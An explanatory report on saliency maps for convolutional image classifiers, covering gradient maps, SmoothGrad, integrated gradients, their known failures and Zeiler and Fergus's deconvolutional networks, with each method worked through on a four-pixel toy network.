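# Saliency maps for convolutional neural networks, and what occlusion tests and deconvolutional networks add to them

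## Convolutional networks and the three questions asked of them

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into a set of scores, one for each category in a fixed list such as "dog", "car" or "keyboard". Researchers built the first ones in the 1980s for tasks such as reading handwritten characters. The networks became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when one of them, AlexNet, won the ImageNet image classification contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Newer designs such as the transformer have since taken over part of that work.

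Training sets the millions of numerical weights in a convolutional network, so nobody writes the rules it follows. The network then gives its answers without reasons. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, called this "deeply unsatisfactory" for a scientific reason and also because people who do not know why a network works can improve it only by trial and error.

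A saliency map explains a small part of why a network scores an image as it does. It is a picture the size of the input, in which the brightest pixels are those where a slight change to the image would change a class's score the most. Two techniques that appeared in the same season of 2013 explain other parts. The occlusion test covers a region of the image and runs the network again. The deconvolutional network projects a learned feature back to pixels. An "attribution map" is any picture that scores pixels or regions by their importance to the output.

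In vision research, "saliency map" also has an older meaning, a prediction of where people will look in a picture, which researchers check against recordings of eye movements. This report uses the term only for maps of what a network's output depends on. A region that everyone looks at may matter little to the network.

### From pixels to a class score

A greyscale image enters the network as a grid of brightness values, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image is three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and passes it through eight layers.

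A convolutional network is built from filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds up the products. The sum is large when the bright and dark parts of the patch line up with the positive and negative weights. The network repeats this calculation at each position across the image, and the resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that detects a vertical edge in one place can detect it anywhere in the image. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time.

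Next, the ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(x, 0), which keeps positive responses and sets negative ones to zero. Max pooling then keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood of the feature map, here 3 by 3. This preserves the strength of a match but discards its exact position. After pooling, each of the 96 feature maps measures 55 by 55.

The second layer treats those 96 maps as its input image and applies filters of its own, so that its features are combinations of first-layer features, and the later layers continue in the same way. After five convolutional layers 9,216 numbers remain. The last layers are fully connected, which means that each of their units takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, and they end in one number per class, the class score or logit. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and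 divides by the total, so that

p(class c) = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all classes.

The probabilities add up to one, so a class can become more probable just because another class's score has fallen. It therefore matters whether a method reports scores or probabilities.

### A network of four pixels

A network small enough to compute by hand illustrates all of these steps, and the following sections use it for every technique. Its input is a row of four pixels, split into a left pair and a right pair. It applies two filters, f = (1, −1) and g = (−1, 1), to each pair. Filter f responds positively where brightness falls from left to right, and g responds positively where it rises, so both are edge detectors of the smallest possible size.

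*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that edge filters in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and in other vision models almost always come in mirrored pairs like this, with opposite signs. It explains that one filter detects edges only at some offsets, and its negative detects them at the offsets the first one misses.

After the filters come a ReLU and max pooling over the two pairs, which leave one number per filter, F and G. The class scores are

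class 1 = F + 2G

class 2 = 3F − G.

For the input A = (2, 1, 0, 3) the calculation runs as follows.

| | f | f after ReLU | g | g after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pair (2, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Right pair (0, 3) | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Larger of the two | | F = 1 (left) | | G = 3 (right) |

Class 1 scores 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and class 2 scores 3 × 1 − 3 = 0. The softmax gives class 1 a probability of about 99.9%.

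Other inputs produce the same scores. Adding 10 to every pixel, which gives (12, 11, 10, 13), has no effect because the filters respond only to the difference within a pair. Swapping the pairs, which gives (0, 3, 2, 1), also leaves the scores unchanged, since max pooling discards which pair held the larger response. Someone who knows only that class 1 scored 7 therefore cannot tell which side of the image the rising edge was on. Finding out requires going back through the network.

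### Gradients and backpropagation

The usual way to trace a class score back to the pixels uses derivatives. A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises a class score by 0.03, the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel is 3. A negative derivative means that brightening the pixel lowers the score. The gradient is the full list of derivatives, one per input. For an image, that means one for each number in the image, so the gradient can also be displayed as a picture.

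One could estimate the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel by changing the pixels slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network, but this would take about 150,000 runs for one photograph. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe it as starting from the final result and working backwards, finding the derivative of that result with respect to each earlier step until it reaches the inputs. Each step multiplies the derivative it receives by its own local derivative. For a weighted sum, the local derivative is the weight. A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max-pooling passes the whole derivative to the position that held the maximum, because a slight change to any smaller response would not have changed the maximum.

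Training a network also requires this procedure, backpropagation, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe in *Deep Learning* as the algorithm that indicates how a machine should change its internal parameters. Training uses the derivatives of the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer was, with respect to the weights. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million labelled images for about twelve days on one graphics card. A saliency map instead uses the derivatives of a class score with respect to the pixels, while the weights stay fixed.

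### Three questions

Three methods answer different questions about a convolutional network. A gradient saliency map shows which parts of the image the output is sensitive to, an occlusion test shows what happens to the output when a region is removed, and a deconvolutional network shows what pattern a learned feature responds to.

These questions are easy to confuse. *Lecture Notes in Deep Learning*, from FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg, introduces gradient methods as a way to find the pixel "most significant to a neuron", and then explains this as the pixel whose change would cause a large variation in the output. A pixel can be insignificant in this sense but significant in another. For example, a unit that computes 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which requires only a ReLU, outputs 1 at x = 5. A slight change to x makes no difference there, so the derivative is zero, but setting x to 0 drops the output to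 0. Both measurements are correct, even though the input has no importance by sensitivity and accounts for the entire output by removal.

The question about features also concerns a different object, a unit inside the network, which may respond strongly to something in the photograph that hardly affects the final decision. Georgia Tech's deep learning course, *CS 4803 / 7643*, puts what individual neurons respond to under one heading and how pixels affect the network's decisions under another, where it covers both occlusion maps and gradients. This coarser division is reasonable for teaching, but it hides the difference between changing pixels slightly and removing them.

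### What could be seen before 2013

The question about features had the longest history of the three. It is easy to answer for the first layer, because each filter there has one weight per pixel and colour and can be displayed as a small picture. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes the 96 filters of AlexNet's first layer, each 11 by 11 pixels, as detectors of oriented edges, frequencies and blobs of opposed colours. Second-layer filters have weights on feature maps instead of pixels, so they can't be displayed this way. Zeiler and Fergus noted that visualisation was common but mostly stopped at the first layer for this reason.

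In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) looked for ways to visualize what units above the first layer respond to. One way is to search a dataset for the images that excite a unit most, but they noted that it is hard to decide how many images to keep, work out what those images have in common, and tell which part of each one excited the unit. Lee and colleagues had earlier pictured a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of the first-layer filters it is most strongly connected to. This is quick, but it leaves out the nonlinear steps between the layers.

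Their own proposal, activation maximisation, drops the dataset and treats the image as the unknown. Write h(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on input x. The method looks for

x* = arg max h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

The constraint fixes the overall size, or norm, of the input. Without it, multiplying every pixel by ten would often raise the activation. A first-layer unit needs no search because the best pattern is proportional to the filter. In the four-pixel network, the pair of a given norm that activates f most is a positive multiple of (1, −1). For higher units, Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels. They computed the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, moved the image a step in that direction, rescaled it to the average norm of the training examples, and repeated these steps until the activation stopped rising by much.

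They tested this on two kinds of network trained without labels, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, neither of them convolutional. The data were 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For a given unit, nine random starting points mostly led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a single peak. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes like incomplete digits, and some trained on natural patches produced corners. When they fed each optimised pattern back in and recorded all the units, the unit it was made for usually responded most strongly.

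The first layer alone is a poor guide to what a network has learned. The first-layer filters of a deep belief network trained on natural image patches looked unpromising, but its second layer contained recognisable edge and grating detectors. Erhan and colleagues remarked that they might have dismissed the model if they had looked only at its first layer.

The method did not scale well. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single maximum, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that it had worked on digits and tiny patches only because they are simple. They hoped that convolutional networks would be easier to handle. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes images with about 125 times as many pixels as those 20 by 20 patches.

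Le and colleagues used activation maximisation to picture whole classes in a large unsupervised autoencoder, according to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For a kind of convolutional network, Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* shows both a unit's optimal input and the directions in which that input can vary while the unit keeps responding. Zeiler and Fergus objected that activation maximisation needs careful initialisation and gives no information about these invariances, and that the invariances of higher layers are far too complex for the quadratic approximation used to picture them. An optimised image is also generated for a unit rather than from a particular photograph, so it cannot show what in a given photograph activated the unit.

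Activation maximisation is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) restates the 2009 formula almost unchanged, though without the norm constraint. More effort now goes into making the results legible. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation often produces high-frequency artefacts, and it adopts a remedy from 2017, rotating, scaling and cropping the image at random between steps.

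The pattern with the highest activation is not always the clearest. Erhan and colleagues kept whichever of their nine runs gave the highest activation, but *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the method to a model that predicts the responses of brain regions, advises against that rule. For a region selective for faces, the cleanest face came from a run that did not have the highest activation. The paper also cautions that the optimised patterns exceed anything in natural images, which makes it risky to infer from them what a region encodes. Constraints can pull the image back towards natural ones, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that people design these constraints by hand and may build their own biases into the picture.

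## Gradient saliency maps (2010–2013) and the detail they leave out

Activation maximisation repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the image, changing the image a little each time. A gradient saliency map requires computing that gradient only once, for an unchanged photograph.

### Explanation vectors

The idea is older than its use on convolutional networks. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) set it out in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2010. They wanted to know which features of one particular case had led a classifier to its answer, whereas the usual feature-selection methods give a single ranking for a whole dataset. For a classifier that outputs a probability p of the positive class, their "explanation vector" at a case x₀ is

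η(x₀) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x₀.

Here ∇p is the gradient of p, with one signed entry per feature.

Baehrens and colleagues ran their main test on chemistry data, where they could check the explanations against known results. They described 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a classifier on 2,000 of them to predict which cause mutations in DNA, and computed explanation vectors for the rest. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures promote mutations. Nine of these had positive gradients, and their mean rank was 19 when all 142 were ranked by average gradient. Five substructures known to have the opposite effect had a mean rank of 138. The gradients for individual compounds also showed an exception that a ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden. One of the ten promoters, epoxide, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contain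 it, which agrees with an established finding that steroids are immune to its effect.

Baehrens and colleagues also tried the method on images, using a classifier trained on 100 handwritten twos and eights of 16 by 16 pixels. For some of the twos, the explanation vector showed which strokes to add to make an eight. They also noted that where the probability is flat, the gradient is zero and gives no meaningful explanation.

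### The method for convolutional networks

In December 2013, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman of the University of Oxford applied the idea to a convolutional network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They trained a network similar to AlexNet on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

They started from a case in which importance is easy to read off. Suppose the score of class c were a plain weighted sum of the pixels of an image I:

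S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c.

The size of each weight would then give the importance of its pixel. The score of a real network is far from a weighted sum, but close to a given image I₀ one can approximate it by one, using the first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The weights are now the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and they hold only near this image. One backward pass gives all of them. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and they kept the largest of the three absolute values, which left one number per pixel. For the maps they published, they did this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged the results. (The same paper shows that a deconvolutional network performs nearly the same backward pass.)

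On the four-pixel network with input A, the steps give the following.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient of class 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Saliency map for class 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of class 2 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Saliency map for class 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The score for class 1 is F + 2G. F took its value from the left pair, so the gradient for that pair is the weights of filter f, (1, −1). G took its value from the right pair, so the gradient there is twice the weights of filter g, (−2, 2). The score for class 2 is 3F − G, so the gradient is 3 × (1, −1) for the left pair and −1 × (−1, 1) for the right pair.

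Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the score before the softmax. The two gradients can have opposite signs for the same pixel. On input A, the gradient of class 1's probability is about 0.0009 × (−2, 2, −3, 3). Brightening the first pixel raises the score of class 1, but it raises the score of class 2 three times as fast, so class 1 becomes less probable. The probability gradient is also tiny, because class 1's probability is already 99.9% and can hardly rise further.

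### A test on object locations

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and tested this in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet contest (ILSVRC-2013), which requires a box around the object as well as a label. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of the saliency map as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30% quantile as samples of the background's. They then used GraphCut, an existing segmentation program, to divide the image into foreground and background by colour. They drew a box around the largest connected piece of the foreground, and repeated the whole procedure for each of the network's five most likely classes.

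The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained for localisation. The Oxford network had trained only on image labels, without boxes or outlines. The Oxford group's entry from the previous year, which did train on locations, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

This is good evidence that the brightest pixels tend to fall on the object, but the 46.4% also depends on whether the classifier found the right label and how well the colour segmentation worked. The comparison with 50.0% is weaker evidence, because the 2012 entry used a different kind of classifier. The paper also did not report the score of a fixed box in the middle of the picture, which would have been a useful comparison because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

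Simonyan and colleagues added the colour segmentation because they suspected that the map "might capture only the most discriminative part of an object". If a network recognises a dog by its face, for example, the body stays dark in the map even though it is part of the object.

### What the map leaves out

Taking the absolute value of each derivative removes its sign. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that whether this helps depends on the images. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive derivative marks evidence for the digit. On ImageNet, absolute values gave clearer maps. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that this is because the sign there depends on the surroundings. A white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives, and a dark ball on a bright background would have negative ones.

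Keeping the gradient's sign would also not show whether a region counted for or against the class. In the gradient for class 1, the second pixel has a derivative of −1, even though its edge adds 1 to the score. The negative sign means only that brightening this pixel would weaken the edge. For class 2, the rising edge on the right lowers the score by 3, but it appears in the saliency map as two moderately bright pixels, just as evidence in favour would.

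The brightness of a region shows how fast the score would respond to a small change there, not how much the region contributed. The left edge adds 3 to the score of class 2 and the right edge subtracts 3, so they contribute equally in magnitude, but the map assigns 3 to each pixel on the left and 1 to each pixel on the right. The derivative is also reliable only for small changes. If the second pixel of A rises from 1 to 2, the score of class 1 falls from 7 to 6, as the derivative of −1 predicts. If the pixel rises to 6, the derivative predicts a score of 2, but the network returns 8 because the left pair has become a rising edge stronger than the one on the right.

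The map also doesn't show what pattern the network matched. For class 1, it gives both pixels of each pair the same brightness, though the left pair matched a falling edge and the right pair a rising one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says more generally that saliency maps highlight the pixels a network uses to make a prediction without explaining how it uses them.

A list of separate derivatives also does not show how regions work together. Take the input B = (0, 3, 0, 2), which has a rising edge in each half. The left edge is stronger, so max pooling keeps it, G is 3 and class 1 scores 6. The gradient is (−2, 2, 0, 0), so the right half of the saliency map is black. Yet flattening the left pair to (0, 0) lowers the score only to 4, because max pooling then keeps the right edge. No single derivative can show that the right edge can substitute for the left one.

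Gradient maps can also miss features because of saturation, the flatness that Baehrens and colleagues had described. The unit 1 − max(1 − x, 0) from the previous section is saturated at x = 5, where its gradient is zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the same function to show that a feature can be responsible for the whole output and get no attribution. In a photograph, a feature can appear dark in the map because it is so clear that the network's response to it has levelled off.

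### Why the maps are noisy

Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Bright pixels cluster roughly on the object, but many others are scattered across the picture for no visible reason. Backpropagation returns the exact derivatives, so the speckle is not a computing error. Smilkov and colleagues thought the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, but considered it more likely that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. To check, they moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice, and recorded the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The derivatives changed greatly, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. This is direct evidence from a trained network, but it comes from only one pixel in one photograph.

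Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) gave a mathematical reason for such fluctuations in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They were studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built randomly weighted networks that take one number and output another, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With a single hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

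"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L for a unit L layers below the output, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every ReLU is active. In each layer, about half of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. The correlation falls far more slowly in residual networks, which add shortcuts that carry a signal past each layer. When these networks also use batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of the activations, it falls roughly as 1/√L.

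The proof covers fully connected networks before training, though Balduzzi and colleagues found similar behaviour in convolutional networks on real data. They expected shattering to decrease during training. Shattered gradients are a plausible cause of the speckle in the maps of trained networks, and the observation by Smilkov and colleagues is consistent with this. However, neither paper establishes how much of the speckle shattering causes.

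### Near-identical maps for different classes

Rudin (2018) raised a more serious objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She printed a photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. She attributed this to the tendency of saliency maps to highlight edges, which are the same whichever class is being explained. She also objected to publishing maps only for the correct class, because this hides the problem from readers, and argued that a map could look convincing even if the model were always wrong.

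The figure labels its heat maps "attention maps", a name for several methods, so it is weak evidence about gradients in particular. The four-pixel network shows that gradient maps can change with the class, since on input A the brighter half is on the right for class 1 and on the left for class 2. Smilkov and colleagues looked for the same effect in photographs of two objects, such as a cat and a dog. They computed a map for each class, scaled both to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. The differences partly separated the objects, most clearly for their own smoothed version of the gradient and least clearly for guided backpropagation, a relative of the deconvolutional network. They judged this by eye on a handful of images.

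Both observations can be right. Every class score combines the same features in different proportions, so its gradient combines the same feature gradients in different proportions. The maps therefore differ when a photograph activates several features in different places, as A does, but hardly differ when it activates one feature in one place. On input B, where only G is active, the gradients are (−2, 2, 0, 0) for class 1 and (1, −1, 0, 0) for class 2. After taking absolute values and scaling the brightest pixel to white, as is usual for display, the two maps are identical, though the edge is evidence for class 1 and against class 2. A single dog on a plain background is closer to B than to A. Rudin's example therefore shows that maps for different classes can look alike, but not that gradient maps ignore the class in general. Her advice to look at the maps for several classes is still sound.

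### Three repairs

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, deals with the speckle. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this n times with fresh noise and averages the maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Averaging cancels fluctuations that differ between noisy copies and keeps the derivatives that stay the same. On Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, a σ of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. Fifty copies require fifty backward passes instead of one.

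Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than the plain ones. They had no measure of whether the smoothed maps reflected the network more accurately, and they conceded that the sharpening might have other causes. The average describes a neighbourhood of images instead of the image itself, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the result a little less precise as a local attribution than the plain gradient. SmoothGrad fixes saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. For the saturated unit at x = 5, noise with a σ of 0.5 would practically never bring x below 1, so the average derivative would still be zero.

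Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by its pixel's value to estimate the pixel's contribution to the score, rather than the score's sensitivity to the pixel. For a plain weighted sum, the product is exactly what the pixel adds to the total. For class 1 on input A, the products are (2, −1, 0, 6), which add up to the score of 7. The left-edge pair sums to 1 and the right-edge pair to 6, the amounts that F and 2G contribute. For class 2, the same sums are 3 and −3, so the evidence against the class now has a minus sign.

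However, multiplying by the pixel value gives every pixel with the value 0 a score of 0. The third pixel of A scores 0, although the rising edge exists only because that pixel is darker than its neighbour. Smilkov and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If 0 stands for black, every pixel of the ball scores 0. They also warned that the multiplication makes the map sharper partly because it copies edges from the photograph. Nor does it fix saturation, because a zero derivative stays zero after multiplication, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

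*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to address saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan started from two conditions that they thought any attribution method should meet. The first, which they called sensitivity, is that if an input differs from a reference input in only one feature and the network's output also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule wherever the network is saturated. The second is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently.

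The method chooses a reference image x′, the baseline, which is often black. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In practice, a sum over discrete steps approximates the integral, with one backward pass per step. For the saturated unit, on the path from 0 to 5, the derivative is 1 for the first fifth and 0 after that. The integral is 0.2, and multiplying by 5 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

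The flat part of the path is still included in the calculation, and the derivatives there can fluctuate as they do elsewhere. *Integrated Decision Gradients* treats this as a saturation problem within the method and proposes concentrating on the part of the path where the model makes its decision.

A more basic difficulty is that the result depends on the baseline, and the method does not determine which baseline to use. With a black baseline, (0, 0, 0, 0), integrated gradients gives (2, −1, 0, 6) for class 1 on input A, the same as gradient times input. With a uniform grey baseline, (2, 2, 2, 2), it gives (0, 1, 4, 2). Both baselines score 0 and both sets of numbers add up to 7, but the third pixel goes from no credit to the largest share. After other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations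 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain sets of conditions. Their proofs concern methods that take a baseline as given, so they do not determine which one to use.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients redistribute the score among the pixels more carefully, but they still give one number per pixel, so they don't show which pattern the network matched.

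### Adding a constant to every image

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues showed a weakness of the last two repairs. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It has the same weights as the first, but the constants in its first layer are changed to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks therefore give the same output for every digit, and the researchers argued that an attribution method should give the same map for both.

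The plain gradient passed this test because a constant shift does not change derivatives. Gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a baseline set to the darkest value in the data, which shifts with the images. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method it averaged.

The four-pixel network can reproduce this result without adjustment, since adding 10 to every pixel doesn't change its scores. The table gives the attributions for class 1.

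| | Input (2, 1, 0, 3) | Input (12, 11, 10, 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1, −2, 2) | (1, −1, −2, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1, 0, 6) | (12, −11, −20, 26) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, −1, 0, 6) | (12, −11, −20, 26) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the input | (2, −1, 0, 6) | (2, −1, 0, 6) |

A baseline that moves with the data solves only part of the problem. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a uniform value, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated-gradients maps for every baseline they tried. They also showed that a shift can be designed to steer gradient times input towards a picture chosen in advance, using a hand-drawn cat as the example.

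The failures are arguably partly a matter of definition. In the shifted data, zero stands for white instead of black, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros now compares the digit with a white page, which should give a different result. Even so, such a map means little to someone who does not know how the pixels were encoded and which baseline the method used. A plain gradient map can be read without either piece of information. The plain gradient is the least informative of these methods about how much each pixel contributes to the output, but it also involves the fewest hidden choices.

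### Gradient maps in 2026

Recent work still uses the plain gradient and describes it similarly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that its preface credits largely to an AI model, teaches the 2013 method and notes that the raw maps tend to be noisy. It also tests whether the maps can reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant cue. The test network learned to tell cats from cars on photographs in which every car picture had a small white square in the top-left corner. It classified 98% of test images correctly when they had the square and 63% when they did not, which shows that it relied on the square.

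On images with the square, the brightest point of the saliency map fell inside it 96% of the time. On images without it, the brightest point still fell in that corner 56% of the time. The corresponding figures for Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer, were 100% and 92%. Neither map peaked there for a network trained without the square. These results come from one small network and a shortcut with a known location, so the percentages may not carry over to others. The 56% figure still illustrates what the gradient measures. The map was bright in an empty corner because a change there would have altered the score.

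Cohen and Gilmore (2026) write in *ConwayNet* that gradient saliency "measures sensitivity, not reliance". They added a fixed rule, modelled on Conway's Game of Life, to the layers of several small networks, and found that the saliency maps then concentrated on the object. They did not take the maps as proof, so they also replaced pixels of MNIST digits with random noise and measured the accuracy. The two tests agreed for their convolutional network. Noise on the digit cut accuracy to 60.5%, while noise on an equal number of background pixels left it at 96.3%.

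The tests disagreed for Cohen and Gilmore's fully connected network. Its saliency map also gave more weight to the digit, but accuracy was lower with noise on the background (79.8%) than with noise on the digit (85.3%). They traced the map to the rule they had added, which responds most strongly near the strokes regardless of what the network has learned. When they blocked the gradient from passing through that rule, the map almost disappeared.

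## Deconvolutional networks: projecting a learned feature back to pixels (2010–2014)

A gradient saliency map can mark the right region of a photograph without showing what pattern the network matched there. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show that pattern as an image. The deconvnet began in 2010 as a way to learn features from unlabelled images.

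### From learning features to inspecting them

A convolutional network computes features from an image. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, went in the other direction and modelled the image as a sum of features. Each filter f_k has a feature map z_k that specifies where in the image to place copies of the filter and how strong to make them. Given a greyscale image y and a set of filters, the method looks for the maps that minimise

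(λ/2) ‖Σ_k (z_k ∗ f_k) − y‖² + Σ_k |z_k|,

where ∗ stands for convolution. The first term penalises any difference between the sum and the image. The second penalises activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Without it, many different sets of maps would reproduce the image equally well, because the maps hold more numbers than the image does. Working back from an image to the maps that produce it is a deconvolution problem, like recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred one, which explains the name.

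The researchers stacked three such layers and trained them on unlabelled photographs, one set of fruit and vegetables and another of city scenes. The first layer learned edges, the second learned corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third learned larger arrangements such as boxes and parallel lines.

This model had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) added max pooling and switches in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*. A switch records the position of the maximum in a pooling neighbourhood, so that a signal projected back to pixels can return to that position. To see what a feature had learned, they found its strongest activation in the training images and projected it down to pixels using that image's switches.

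They also tested whether the switches mattered. The reconstructions blurred when they spread each activation evenly over its neighbourhood instead, and became jittery when they put it in the centre. In both cases, a classifier that used the reconstructed features recognised fewer objects.

With a standard classifier on top, the 2011 model reached 71.0% accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. Two years later, Zeiler and Fergus reached 86.5% on the same collection with features from a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labeled images. They attached a deconvnet to the trained network only to inspect its features, and did not train the deconvnet itself.

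### The projection, step by step

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, which records the switches at every pooling layer. The user picks one activation and sets all the others in its layer to zero. Three operations then carry the signal down one layer:

1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position its switch recorded and fills the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
2. Rectification applies the ReLU to the signal, setting negative values to zero.
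3. Filtering convolves the result with the network's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The operations repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. The 2011 model did not rectify the signal on its way to the pixels, since its features could be negative. Zeiler and Fergus added rectification because a ReLU network's feature maps never contain negative values, and they reasoned that a valid reconstruction of those maps should not contain them either.

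The third step flips the filter because sliding a flipped filter over a map with a single nonzero entry leaves an unflipped copy of the filter at that place. Filtering therefore draws the pattern that each active feature responds to.

On the four-pixel network with input A = (2, 1, 0, 3), the projection of feature G runs as follows.

| Step | Left pair | Right pair |
|---|---|---|
| Keep G = 3, set F to zero, unpool (G's switch points right) | 0 | 3 |
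| Rectify | 0 | 3 |
| Draw 3 copies' worth of g = (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−3, 3) |

The result is (0, 0, −3, 3), a rising edge (a dark pixel followed by a bright one) on the right. For the input with the pairs swapped, (0, 3, 2, 1), the class scores are the same but the projection is (−3, 3, 0, 0), because the switch records the position that max pooling discards. Spreading the activation evenly, as in the 2011 test, would give (−1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5), an edge at half strength in both positions.

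The projection differs from a crop of the image. The right pair of A contains the pixels (0, 3). Adding 10 to every pixel changes them to (10, 13), but the projection stays at (−3, 3) because overall brightness doesn't affect the feature's response.

### Upsampling layers of the same name

"Deconvolution" now more often refers to a layer that enlarges feature maps, for example in networks that generate images or label every pixel of a photograph. This layer, a transposed convolution, inserts zeros between the entries of a feature map and then convolves the result with a filter. In *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?*, Shi, Caballero and colleagues (2016) traced the layer to Zeiler's papers and reported that it became widely used after the success of the 2013 visualisation work.

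The filtering step of a deconvnet is also a transposed convolution, but an upsampling layer usually learns its own filters and has no switches to record the pooling positions. Shi and colleagues therefore treat a layer that stores these positions as a distinct operation.

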